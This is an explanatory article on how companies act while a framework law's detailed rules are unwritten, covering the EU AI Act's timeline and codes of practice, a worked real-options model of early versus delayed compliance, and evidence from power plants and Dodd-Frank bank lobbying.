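# How AI developers behave between the passing of a law and the writing of its detailed rules

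## What a framework law leaves unfinished

A framework law is a statute that sets general duties and leaves their detail to later texts. Many current artificial intelligence (AI) laws take this form. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, obliges companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess and mitigate those models' large-scale risks, but it does not specify which tests they must run or what results would count as safe enough. Regulators, standards bodies and expert groups supply such detail later in agency regulations, guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards, which are collectively called implementing rules.

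The interim period runs from the passing of a framework law until its detailed rules exist and a regulator can enforce them. It can last for years, and in that time companies have to decide how much to do and how soon. Some comply early and others wait. Many lobby over the drafts or ask for later deadlines. A firm may also time a product launch around a legal date, or make public promises before any rule obliges it to act. AI developers face these choices under the AI Act and under newer laws in South Korea and several American states. Researchers have measured the same kind of behaviour in two older cases: American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation, and companies that handle personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Californian privacy law.

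### Why legislatures delegate the detail

Lawmakers leave details out of a framework law partly because they lack time. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, its draft had nothing on the models behind chatbots. Lawmakers added a chapter on these models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, describes this as a hasty response. Writing test procedures into the statute as well would probably have delayed the whole Act.

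Lawmakers would also have lacked the knowledge to write the detailed rules themselves. Few people in any parliament can judge how to measure whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and most people with that expertise work for developers, universities or specialist institutes. *AI regulation*, a report from the German technology news site Heise, adds that lawmakers found statutory text unsuited to the task because the models and their problems vary so much. They largely left developers and deploying organisations to settle the question through codes or comparable standards.

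Technology also changes faster than statutes do. Amending the AI Act generally requires the full legislative procedure, but the European Commission lists some exceptions in its published answers to questions about the law. It may change the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year. It may also change the threshold of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model belongs to the most dangerous class. That threshold was originally 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and such numbers go out of date quickly.

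The last and less respectable reason to delegate is that it lets people who disagree pass a law anyway. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding "un-tested norms" for the largest models and supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where the member states sit, had put codes of practice in its own draft. The codes appeared in the final closed-door talks. They seem to have come from the paper, though there is no public record of the talks to confirm this. A code gave those who wanted binding rules a legal duty, and gave their opponents a say in what that duty would mean. The argument then moved from the statute to the drafting of the code.

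Legislators can set the date a duty begins in the statute, but if they delegate the detailed rules, the date those are ready depends on how quickly other people work. Most of the difficulties of the interim period come from that mismatch.

### The kinds of implementing rule

Implementing rules vary considerably in how binding they are. In the United States, they are usually agency regulations. The legislature instructs an agency to write rules, the agency publishes a draft for public comment, and the final version has the force of law. The nearest EU equivalents are delegated acts and implementing acts, which the Commission adopts and which are also binding.

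A delegated act changes or supplements "non-essential elements" of a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, restates the procedure for the AI Act. The Commission notifies Parliament and Council of the text, which takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. An implementing act has the narrower purpose of making sure that everyone carries out a law in the same way. A committee of member-state representatives scrutinises it. The Commission must use an implementing act, for example, to set common arrangements for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which firms can test AI systems before selling them.

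Guidelines set out the Commission's own reading of the law. They do not bind courts, and developers may depart from them. But the Commission also supervises the developers of the largest models, so a developer that departs from the guidelines knows in advance that its supervisor reads the law differently.

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system or model that conforms to it also complies with the Act. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard addresses, according to *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

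Codes of practice, like standards, are voluntary, but they carry less legal weight. The difference matters most for developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks.

### The duties of general-purpose providers, and two ways to meet them

Under the Act, a model's provider is the firm that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text of the provision, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting opt-outs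 by rights holders who do not want their work used for training. And it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, provides a template for this summary, which providers must use even though no legislature voted on it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

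Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Providers of models that carry this risk must notify the Commission of them. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and keep an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

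Almost every operative word here needs further definition. Two competent engineers could both cite the statute and still disagree about what is "adequate", what is "sufficiently detailed" or what the "state of the art" in testing is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is the main attempt to settle such questions for now.

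A provider that signs the Code may rely on it "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. This gives the provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission still decides whether the argument succeeds. Following a listed standard offers more protection, because the provider is presumed to comply and a regulator who doubts it has to overcome that presumption. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union said that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". When the Code came out, no provider could use a standard instead, because the Commission had not asked the standardisation bodies for one on general-purpose models.

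A firm can also refuse both. It can then design its own methods, but it has to defend them alone and show the Commission that they are "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing the Code also has practical advantages, since the Commission may count a firm's commitments under it in the firm's favour when setting a fine.

The Omnibus also limited how much legal force the Code could gain. Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have made a voluntary document close to binding. Legislators removed that power in 2026. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

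### Four dates and three situations

A law can be in force before any of its duties apply. News reports often describe a law as "in force", but a company can learn very little from that about what it must do. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its earliest duties did not apply until six months later. The European Commission has also used the term loosely, writing that the rules for AI inside regulated products "will enter into force" on a date in 2027 (since postponed), when it meant that they would apply.

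A full timeline of a duty includes four dates: when the legislature adopted it, when it became legally binding on firms (the application date), when the detailed rules came out, and when a regulator could begin to investigate and punish breaches (the enforcement date). Depending on these dates, a company in the interim period can be in any of three situations.

**The duty does not yet apply.** The legislature has adopted it with a later start date. A firm that ignores the duty until then breaks no law and risks only being unprepared when it takes effect. Developers of high-risk systems, meaning AI for heavily regulated uses such as hiring or credit scoring, are in this position at the end of 2026.

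**The duty applies, but without detailed rules.** The firm has to work out for itself what compliance means, and a regulator or court may later disagree. The AI Act's rule on staff training is a small but clear example. From 2 February 2025, every firm that developed or used AI systems had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among its staff. The Commission offered a webinar, a set of questions and answers and a collection of examples, but did not specify what was sufficient. When it proposed changing the rule, it referred to "unspecified obligations". Almost eighteen months after the duty began to apply, the Omnibus replaced it with a milder one, under which firms must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company that built an elaborate training programme in 2025 had therefore done more than the law later required.

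**The duty applies and the detailed rules exist, but no regulator can yet enforce it.** A developer that does nothing is now in breach but faces no immediate penalty. Providers of general-purpose models were in this position for a year. Their duties applied from 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out. But *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes the provision on fines for model providers from that start date, and the Commission's powers of investigation did not apply until the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the European Commission, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

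The situations can overlap. The Act's first prohibitions, on practices such as social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025. The Commission issued guidelines on them the same month, but the Act's chapter on penalties did not apply until August. The same conduct means different things in different situations. A company that has published no risk assessment may be waiting lawfully, may have read a vague duty narrowly, or may be breaking the law at a time when nobody can fine it. People who argue publicly about whether AI developers "comply" often do not distinguish between these cases.

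The table lists the main duties as they stand after the Omnibus. The EU adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, so every row has the same adoption date.

| Duty | Applies from | Main source of detail | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Guidelines, February 2025 | Penalties from 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The Code, July 2025 | From 2 August 2026 |
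| Marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | A code of practice, in drafting in early 2026 | From the application date |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Harmonised standards, delayed | From the application date |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Harmonised standards, delayed | From the application date |

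General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and older high-risk systems can remain exempt for longer if their design does not change significantly. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### What the postponement changed

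The high-risk duties nearly started before their details were ready. The Omnibus, which delayed them, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for uses such as hiring were due to start. Companies had campaigned for the delay. The official reasons, given in the preamble, are that standards, specifications and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Legislators concluded that starting on time would have put the effective application of the duties at risk and raised the cost of meeting them.

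The European Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply a set time after it confirmed that standards and other aids were available, but no more than 16 months later than originally planned for the listed uses and 12 months later for products. This would have directly addressed the problem of rules applying before their details were ready, but left firms unsure when their duties would start. Parliament and Council chose certainty instead and set fixed dates using the proposal's maximum delays.

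They also created more rules for the Commission to write. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits together with existing product-safety law. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts setting out where product law already protects people well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply. If the Commission, and then Parliament and Council, each use all the time they have, manufacturers will get those exemptions around February 2028, half a year before the product rules apply. Guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which would leave the developer of a hiring tool three months to use it.

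Under the preamble, the Commission should have everything ready "in due time", but the amended calendar does not suspend the duties if it fails to. If the standards are delayed again, the duties will still bind developers of hiring and credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027, without a settled account of what they require.

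## The choices open to a firm before the rules are written

A company that sells software for screening job applicants has a start date for its duties under the AI Act, but no finished standards to work from. It can build its testing, record-keeping and risk management now, based on its best guess of what the standards will require, and later pay to redo whatever they contradict. Or it can wait, then do the work in a hurry and perhaps have to explain to a regulator why it had nothing in place. Economists treat this choice as a problem of investing under uncertainty.

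### Why waiting is worth something

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) stressed that a firm usually cannot get its money back if an investment turns out badly, and that it can usually delay the decision. If it waits, it may learn something that changes its mind. The simplest rule for investment, which is to go ahead whenever the expected benefits exceed the costs, ignores both the difficulty of recovering the money and the option to wait.

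A firm in that position holds something like a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy later without any duty to do so. Economists call it a "real option" because the firm may buy a factory or a computer system instead of a share. Investing "kills" the option, as Pindyck put it in a separate paper, so the firm should count the lost option as a cost of acting now. Pindyck calculated that even moderate uncertainty makes a firm's best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse its investments.

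This theory fits some kinds of compliance work better than others. A logging system that engineers have wired into a product is expensive to replace, while a list of the AI tools a company uses costs little to redo. Waiting is worth most when the firm cannot recover its spending and expects to learn a lot from the missing rules. It is worth less if doing the work late is much more expensive, or if a regulator may punish the delay.

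### A worked example

Suppose building a compliance system now costs 10, in any unit of money, and there is a 40% chance that the final rules will differ enough from the firm's guess to require another 6 in rework. The expected cost of building now is 10 + (0.4 × 6) = 12.4.

If the firm waits, it builds the right system the first time, but pays 11 because it has to hurry and because every other late firm is hiring the same auditors. The regulator may also punish it later for its conduct in the interim. The punishment costs 20 and has a probability of q, so waiting has an expected cost of 11 + 20q. This is less than the other choice's cost of 12.4 if the chance of punishment is below 7%.

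If the regulator convinced firms that just one in ten of those that waited would be punished, they would save money by starting early. But the hiring-software company's legal duties do not apply yet, so its q is close to zero, and on these numbers it should wait. Its main worry is the cost of last-minute work. If late guidance raised that cost from 11 to 13, the company would do better to build now, even with no risk of punishment.

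The comparison changes if there is a 25% chance that the law is dropped before the firm has to comply. If it is dropped, the firm needs no rework, builds nothing late and faces no punishment. Building now still costs 10, but the expected rework falls from 2.4 to 1.8, for a total of 11.8. The expected cost of waiting falls much further, to 0.75 × (11 + 20q), or 8.25 + 15q. Waiting is now cheaper as long as q, the chance of punishment if the law survives, is below about 24%.

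| Chance that the law is dropped | Expected cost of building now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4 | 11 + 20q | 7% |
| 25% | 11.8 | 8.25 + 15q | about 24% |
| 50% | 11.2 | 5.5 + 10q | 57% |

The threshold moves so far because a firm that builds early spends its 10 even if the law disappears, while a firm that waits pays nothing in that case. Once the law's chance of survival drops below about 35%, waiting is cheaper even for a firm certain to be punished if the law survives.

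Doubt about whether a law will survive therefore discourages early compliance, in this example far more than doubt about the law's content does. Doubt about content alone would raise the threshold to 24% only if the chance of rework rose from 40% to over 95%. So a campaign for repeal that firms take seriously can change what they do long before it succeeds, or even if it fails.

The same arithmetic applies to a firm that doubts whether the law covers it. The law firm Slaughter and May says this worry is common under the AI Act. Its briefing *The EU AI Act*, on the problems providers faced after August 2026, describes companies with older data-analysis products that cannot tell whether these count as "AI systems". For such a company, the 25% could stand for the chance that the law survives but turns out not to apply to its product.

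### Choices between building and waiting

Most firms have options between doing everything and doing nothing. In *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment*, Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse (2011) described five ways for managers to cope when environmental rules are uncertain. They can bet on the most likely rule, choose a "robust" course that works under any rule, delay, make a big commitment with fallbacks in case it fails, or try to shape the rule.

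To add the robust route to the example, suppose that 6 of the 10 goes on work that any version of the rules would require, such as documenting how the software was tested. The firm does that part now and leaves the rest, which costs 4.4 instead of 4 because it is late. The total is 10.4 + 20q. If the law is certain to survive, this is cheaper than delaying all the work at any value of q, and cheaper than building everything now if q is below 10%. With a 25% chance that the law is dropped, however, the cost becomes 9.3 + 15q and delaying all the work is again cheaper, by about 1, so even the robust route makes sense only if the firm has some confidence that the law will survive. A regulator could make this route more attractive by treating half-prepared firms more leniently than idle ones, which the example assumes it does not do.

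Firms combine strategies in practice. *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate* (Engau and Hoffmann, 2011) surveyed companies worldwide that did not know what climate rules would follow the Kyoto Protocol. It sorted their strategies into offensive, defensive and passive ones, and found four typical combinations. "Daredevils" used only offensive strategies, "coordinators" added defensive ones, "hedgers" used all three kinds, and "gamblers" did nothing in particular about the uncertainty. Companies that perceived more uncertainty used more kinds of strategy, and those that expected the future rules to affect them more tried more actively to cope. A simple model of waiting would not predict the second result. A heavily exposed company has more to gain from delay, but it also has more to lose from being unready and more reason to contest the wording of the rules.

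### Evidence from power plants

Surveys rely on managers' own accounts. The electricity industry offers better evidence, because some American power plants faced more legal doubt than others under the same rule. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which was to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-fired plants in the eastern United States from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the regulated area, argued in court that the rule should not include them. The question stayed open until December 2008, when the court released Minnesota and kept the other two states in.

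Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared plants in these three states with plants elsewhere under the rule. Those in the three states were less likely to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases and are a large, irreversible investment. They more often bought emission permits or cleaner coal, which they could stop buying if they won. The difference remained among companies that owned plants in both groups, so it probably does not come from some companies being more reluctant than others. As the theory predicts, the firms complied in ways they could reverse.

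The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), estimated the average shortfall in pollution cuts at 13%. Many of the plants switched to the expensive equipment after the court upheld the rule. The paper estimated that the delay added $124 million to compliance costs, but the 2017 draft estimated $252 million, so the figure evidently depends on how it is calculated.

Firms' confidence that a law will be enforced can change greatly while its text stays the same, as it did with a later American rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency completed the rule in 2012 and planned to enforce it by 2016, but opponents challenged it all the way to the Supreme Court. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) uses the decisions of coal-fired generators to estimate how likely their owners thought enforcement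 was. A 2023 draft by Gowrisankaran and colleagues puts that probability at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and 99.9% in 2015. In the worked example, a 57% chance that the law will fail, as in the 2014 estimate, makes waiting cheaper unless punishment is more likely than not.

These estimates come from an economic model, not from the owners themselves. They suggest that uncertainty can do more than slow compliance, as some owners left the market rather than pay for equipment under a rule they were unsure of. Settling the question early would have raised the generators' profits by $1.39 billion, but it would also have increased pollution, because fewer plants would have closed. Early certainty would have reduced pollution only where closure was unlikely. An AI developer can make a similar choice by withholding a product from a market.

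A government's record of reversing regulations can weaken firms' response to a new law. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied American states that required utilities to use renewable energy. According to Dorsey's summary, these laws raised investment on average, but by significantly less in states that had reversed a regulation before. In more recent European research, an EconPol policy report by Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) found that firms that regard climate policy as credible are far more willing to invest than firms that do not, and that this gap is larger than the full effect of the carbon price.

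### When firms act anyway

Other studies have found that some firms act early despite the uncertainty. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, gave three motives: to secure resources that competitors also want, to use resources they already have, and to relieve pressure from the institutions around them. An AI company might, for example, hire scarce safety engineers before its competitors do.

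Studies of innovation conflict more directly. *Effect of policy uncertainty on environmental innovation* (2022), which covers 1,026 American firms, reports that policy uncertainty reduces environmental innovation. *Waiting or Acting*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports that polluting firms respond to uncertainty about environmental rules by doing more green research, and that their toxic emissions fall. Its explanation is that research creates options as well as using them up. A firm that has developed a cleaner process can expand it quickly if strict rules come, and loses only the research budget if they don't.

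The two papers may both be right, because one studies uncertainty about economic policy and regulation in general across a broad set of firms, while the other studies the firms most exposed to one kind of rule. That would fit Engau and Hoffmann's finding about exposure. It also suggests that, while they wait for the detailed rules, AI developers might invest in methods for testing their models, which would be useful under almost any rule, and put off the paperwork.

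There is less evidence about AI. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites a growing number of studies and surveys that link legal uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven readiness. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of the annual reports that American listed companies file with the financial regulator, finds that legal risks, including unclear regulation, are the AI risks they disclose most widely. But a company can easily add a sentence to its annual report, and may do so mainly to protect itself from shareholders.

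Ethisphere, a business ethics and compliance company, surveyed 134 mostly large organisations in June and July 2026. Only 2% named regulatory uncertainty as the barrier to responsible use of AI in their ethics and compliance teams. Respondents worried more about wrong answers and leaks of confidential data. They were users of AI, not developers, and the question was about adopting AI, so the result is little evidence of whether they would comply early. Still, it is a reason not to blame every delay on unclear law. None of these sources separates the effect of legal doubt from other influences, which Dorsey could do by comparing plants under the same rule.

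### How the answer differs between firms

Large firms have more options. Marcus and colleagues point out that preparing for several possible outcomes at once takes spare money, which start-ups rarely have. Large firms may also face bigger fines, because regulators often set fines as a share of turnover. If the punishment in the example were 200 instead of 20, and building still cost 10, waiting would be cheaper only while q was below 0.7%. A start-up can more reasonably hope that the regulator will look at bigger companies first.

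A firm can also hope for lighter rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the AI Omnibus proposal extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to small and medium-sized ones. A small firm that had already built the full system would have paid for more than it needed.

A German survey found that large companies were more likely than companies overall to have postponed investments because of uncertain energy policy, although the discussion above suggests that small firms would wait and large ones would move. *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany* (Clean Energy Wire, 2017) reports that 9.1% of all the companies surveyed had done so, compared with 36.2% of those with a turnover above €50 million. Part of the gap may arise because a large company has more projects and so more chances to have postponed one. Still, the survey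 shows that firms with the money to act early don't always do so.

Demand from customers can justify building now even if the chance of punishment is zero. If a firm that waits loses sales worth 3 to competitors who can already show that they comply, its cost of waiting rises from 11 to 14, so it should build now. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many AI vendors outside the EU will first meet the Act in a customer's questionnaire, and that postponing the legal deadline does not postpone these questionnaires. This is what he expects, and he gives no count of them.

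Slaughter and May report that companies providing AI systems are already asking model developers for tools to mark AI-generated content, although the duty to mark it falls on those companies and does not directly bind the developers. A developer may therefore have to meet a demand that is not a legal requirement for it. Similarly, executives surveyed for Trellis' *Action Amid Uncertainty* (2010) had set aside uncertainty about climate regulation and acted because their customers expected it.

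Early compliance is cheap when the rules copy what firms already do. In the example, once the chance of rework falls below one in six, building now is better than waiting, even without any threat of punishment. A company can be fairly confident that the chance is that low if the drafters are writing down its own industry's habits. A company that already follows the practice has also spent most of the 10 anyway. Prompt compliance with such a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule changed what companies do.

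This gives firms a reason to influence the drafting. A company that gets its own methods into the text has less to redo, and its rivals may have to adapt instead. Marcus and colleagues think small firms can also do this through trade associations, but they call it a risky strategy that can easily fail. Regulators may also benefit. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that Illinois and Massachusetts developed their own rules on toxic emissions with the owners of large coal plants, and that state rules of this kind met fewer and weaker court challenges than the federal one. The firms therefore had less reason to doubt that the rules would last, although in some states the rules were also weaker.

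A firm may also delay complying because it wants to influence the rules. A developer will find it awkward to tell regulators that a test is impractical if it has already run that test for a year. Once a firm has complied, it has less reason to want the law repealed, since repeal would spare slower rivals a cost that it has already paid. A company that still hopes to defeat the law may therefore put off complying.

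### What the arithmetic leaves out

The punishment of 20 covers only what a regulator can impose. A developer whose model causes serious harm during the interim may also lose the trust of users and potential hires, even if it broke no rule. But concern for reputation does not always lead to real compliance, because looking responsible can take much less effort than being responsible. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* starts from the idea that uncertainty encourages firms to signal concern in ways that commit them to little. Consistent with this, companies with experience of both American and foreign regulation were less likely to have plans to cut emissions than companies with experience of only one.

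Ethisphere's survey found a comparable gap: 85% of the organisations had a written AI policy, but only 15% required staff to document work done with AI. The survey does not show what caused the gap. Public commitments may even reduce the chance that a binding law follows. If so, the firm's own conduct would change the odds treated as fixed in the example.

A firm's choice also depends on what its rivals do. Waiting is safer when every developer does it, because a regulator will struggle to punish them all, and riskier when most comply, because the few that don't will stand out. Slaughter and May describe providers who feel pressure to sign the EU's codes of practice because competitors have signed, without a clear view of what signing will do for them. A firm that waits can also lose its place in the market. Marcus and colleagues give the example of American carmakers that waited to see what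 would happen after oil prices rose in the early 1970s and lost customers to foreign companies with smaller cars. But AI developers are often more afraid that compliance work will delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead.

The example also treats the firm as one person with one set of estimates. Inside a real company, lawyers may put q at 20% while the product team puts it at zero, and the outcome depends on who controls the budget. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Staff responsible for making AI fair or safe often lacked training and organisational support, and they used the prospect of regulation to win backing for their work. This suggests that a law can have effects before its details exist by strengthening these employees' case within the company. Their case presumably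 weakens when a deadline is postponed. Most of the studies predate the spread of generative AI or do not focus on it, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different.

Finally, some people at these companies want to reduce the risks whether or not a law requires it. If a firm values safety testing at 3 for its own sake, the net cost of building now falls from 12.4 to 9.4, and it will not wait even if it expects no punishment. If there were a 25% chance that the law is dropped, the firm would still build now if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 4%. From outside, such a firm looks the same as one that fears a fine or has a demanding customer.

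## What banks did while the Dodd-Frank rules were being written

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The statute runs to 848 pages but left most of the practical decisions to federal agencies. *Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) counts 398 rulemakings that the act called for, so American banks had to choose on a very large scale between acting and waiting for the rules. The agencies published unusually detailed records of their rulemaking, and banks already reported their finances in a standard form. Researchers could therefore study both how banks lobbied over the missing rules and what they did with their own business in the meantime.

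Much of this research concerns one provision, the Volcker Rule. It bans banks from proprietary trading, which means buying and selling securities for their own profit, and restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. The government insures bank deposits, so taxpayers may have to cover the losses if these trades and investments lose money.

The statute still lets banks trade on behalf of customers, hedge their own risks and act as market makers, who hold a stock of securities so that customers can buy or sell at any time. From outside, these activities can look the same as proprietary trading. If a bank buys bonds from a pension fund and sells them a week later at a higher price, it may have served a customer, made a bet, or both. How much business the banks lost would depend on the definitions, which Congress left to five agencies.

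The Act's timetable required the agencies to finish by about October 2011, but that month they had only a proposal ready. They approved the final rule on 10 December 2013 (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2019, *Banks as Regulated Traders*) and required full compliance from 21 July 2015, exactly five years after the Act became law.

### Comments and meetings

Agencies do not normally have to disclose whom they talk to before they publish a draft rule, but after Dodd-Frank several chose to publish logs of their meetings. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used these logs to study the fifteen months between the signing of the Act and the first draft of the Volcker Rule. She also read the roughly 8,000 letters sent to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a new body of regulators that had to study the rule before the agencies drafted it.

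Most of the letters came from the public, but 7,316 of them, or 91% of all the letters, were versions of one form letter from a campaign by three advocacy groups. Another 515 came from private individuals who wrote in their own words. These averaged 86 words and expressed a lot of anger at the banks, but gave the Council no real guidance on how to interpret the statute. The shortest was one word, "regulate". The longest letter of all, at 19,500 words, came from a securities industry association. Industry letters typically cited statutes, court cases and data to argue for a narrow ban.

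The meetings were much more one-sided.

| Who met the agencies about the Volcker Rule, July 2010 to October 2011 | Contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public-interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors, and their staff | 12 | 2.7% |

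JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, almost as many as the 31 contacts of everyone who might have argued for a strict rule combined. These figures count each organisation that attended a meeting, so one large meeting can add many contacts. At one meeting in April 2011, a trade association brought representatives of 27 financial institutions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Four of the five contacts that public-interest and labour groups had with the SEC came from a single meeting with four unions. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, a comment piece on the final rule, gives a less extreme ratio for the whole three years, with at least 111 meetings for Wall Street groups and 18 for groups that wanted reform.

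Hedge funds, like banks, asked the agencies to read the rule narrowly and set later dates, because they depended on banks' investments. Krawiec had reason to expect more disagreement within the industry, since hedge funds also compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a ban. Large investors such as pension funds hardly took part, although the rule's sponsors had presented it as a way to protect banks' customers from conflicts of interest.

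Many of the requests were for more time. In January 2012 the American Bankers Association told Federal Reserve staff that some banks could not comply by that July, when the ban was due to take effect. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) found many such requests in companies' letters about other Dodd-Frank rules. Libgober suggests that complying in a hurry costs more, that a practice that will soon be illegal may still be very profitable, and that firms may hope a new Congress will be kinder to them.

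That hope had some basis. Republicans won control of the House of Representatives in November 2010, and some members introduced a one-sentence bill to repeal the whole Act. The bill failed, but delay could still help banks. Almost a decade after Dodd-Frank passed, the agencies had not completed a rule on executive pay that the Act required.

### Whether the lobbying changed the rules

Krawiec measured attempts at influence but left open whether they succeeded. The Nation's writer thought the reformers had made a real difference despite being heavily outnumbered. To go beyond impressions, researchers have to measure what a firm gained, and they have tried to do so using share prices, shared wording and citations.

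Libgober used share prices to compare companies that had met Federal Reserve staff before a proposed rule with competitors that had not. The closest competitors were similar in size, political spending and the number of lawyers among their managers and directors. He collected 904 meeting logs from the Federal Reserve and worked out exactly when it had announced 52 proposed and 37 final rules. If investors conclude from a proposal that a company will earn more than they had thought, its share price should rise within minutes or hours.

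In the three hours after the Federal Reserve proposed a rule, shares of companies that had met with its staff gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more than those of their closest competitors. Libgober estimates the total difference at $1.5 billion to $5 billion. After the Federal Reserve announced its final rules, shares of companies that had submitted written comments moved almost exactly like those of their closest competitors.

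His explanation is that staff make the main decisions before they publish a draft and are reluctant to reopen them. Dodd-Frank told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that banks earn on debit card payments reasonable, which it could have done in several ways. In September and October 2010 its staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs. They then proposed a price cap of 12 cents per payment, the median cost in the survey. Some of the Federal Reserve's own governors disliked the idea of setting prices. The proposal also drew 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate. The Federal Reserve still kept the cap but raised it to about 21 cents, a figure that came from the same survey.

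Libgober cautions that a company's shares might have risen just as much without a meeting. Companies with a lot at stake are more likely to ask for one, and matching companies by size and spending may not capture this. The method also covers only listed companies and rules that came out during trading hours, and it misses any influence that investors already expected. The results also depend on which companies are compared. In their earlier paper, Libgober and Carpenter estimated that banks that commented on Federal Reserve rules gained between $3.2 billion and $7 billion more than banks that did not. Libgober's later comparison with the most similar competitors found almost no advantage from commenting.

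*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) looks for lobbyists' words in the rules themselves. It uses 264,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules from seven agencies, and searches for phrases of at least ten words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule, but not in the draft. Among banks and listed companies, the richer ones had more of their wording in the final text. Most of this link seems to come from the quality of their letters, which contained more technical terms and legal citations. Such letters are expensive. Libgober and Carpenter cite a press report that one law firm charged about $100,000 for 17 pages on the definition of a bank-owned hedge fund.

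Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a shared phrase does not prove influence, because the agency and the commenter may both have copied it from a third document. Their measure also counts wording in a rule's preamble, where an agency may repeat a commenter's argument only to reject it. High scores did not go only to commenters with money. Occupy the SEC, an activist group, received one of the five highest after the SEC closed a loophole in the way the group had proposed.

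Ban and You (2019), in *Presence and influence in lobbying*, instead checked which organisations the SEC cited in its final Dodd-Frank rules. More than 2,900 organisations had lobbied on the Act or its rules. The SEC was much more likely to cite those that had met with it or hired its former employees. A citation shows that the SEC noticed an organisation, but the SEC may still have disagreed with it.

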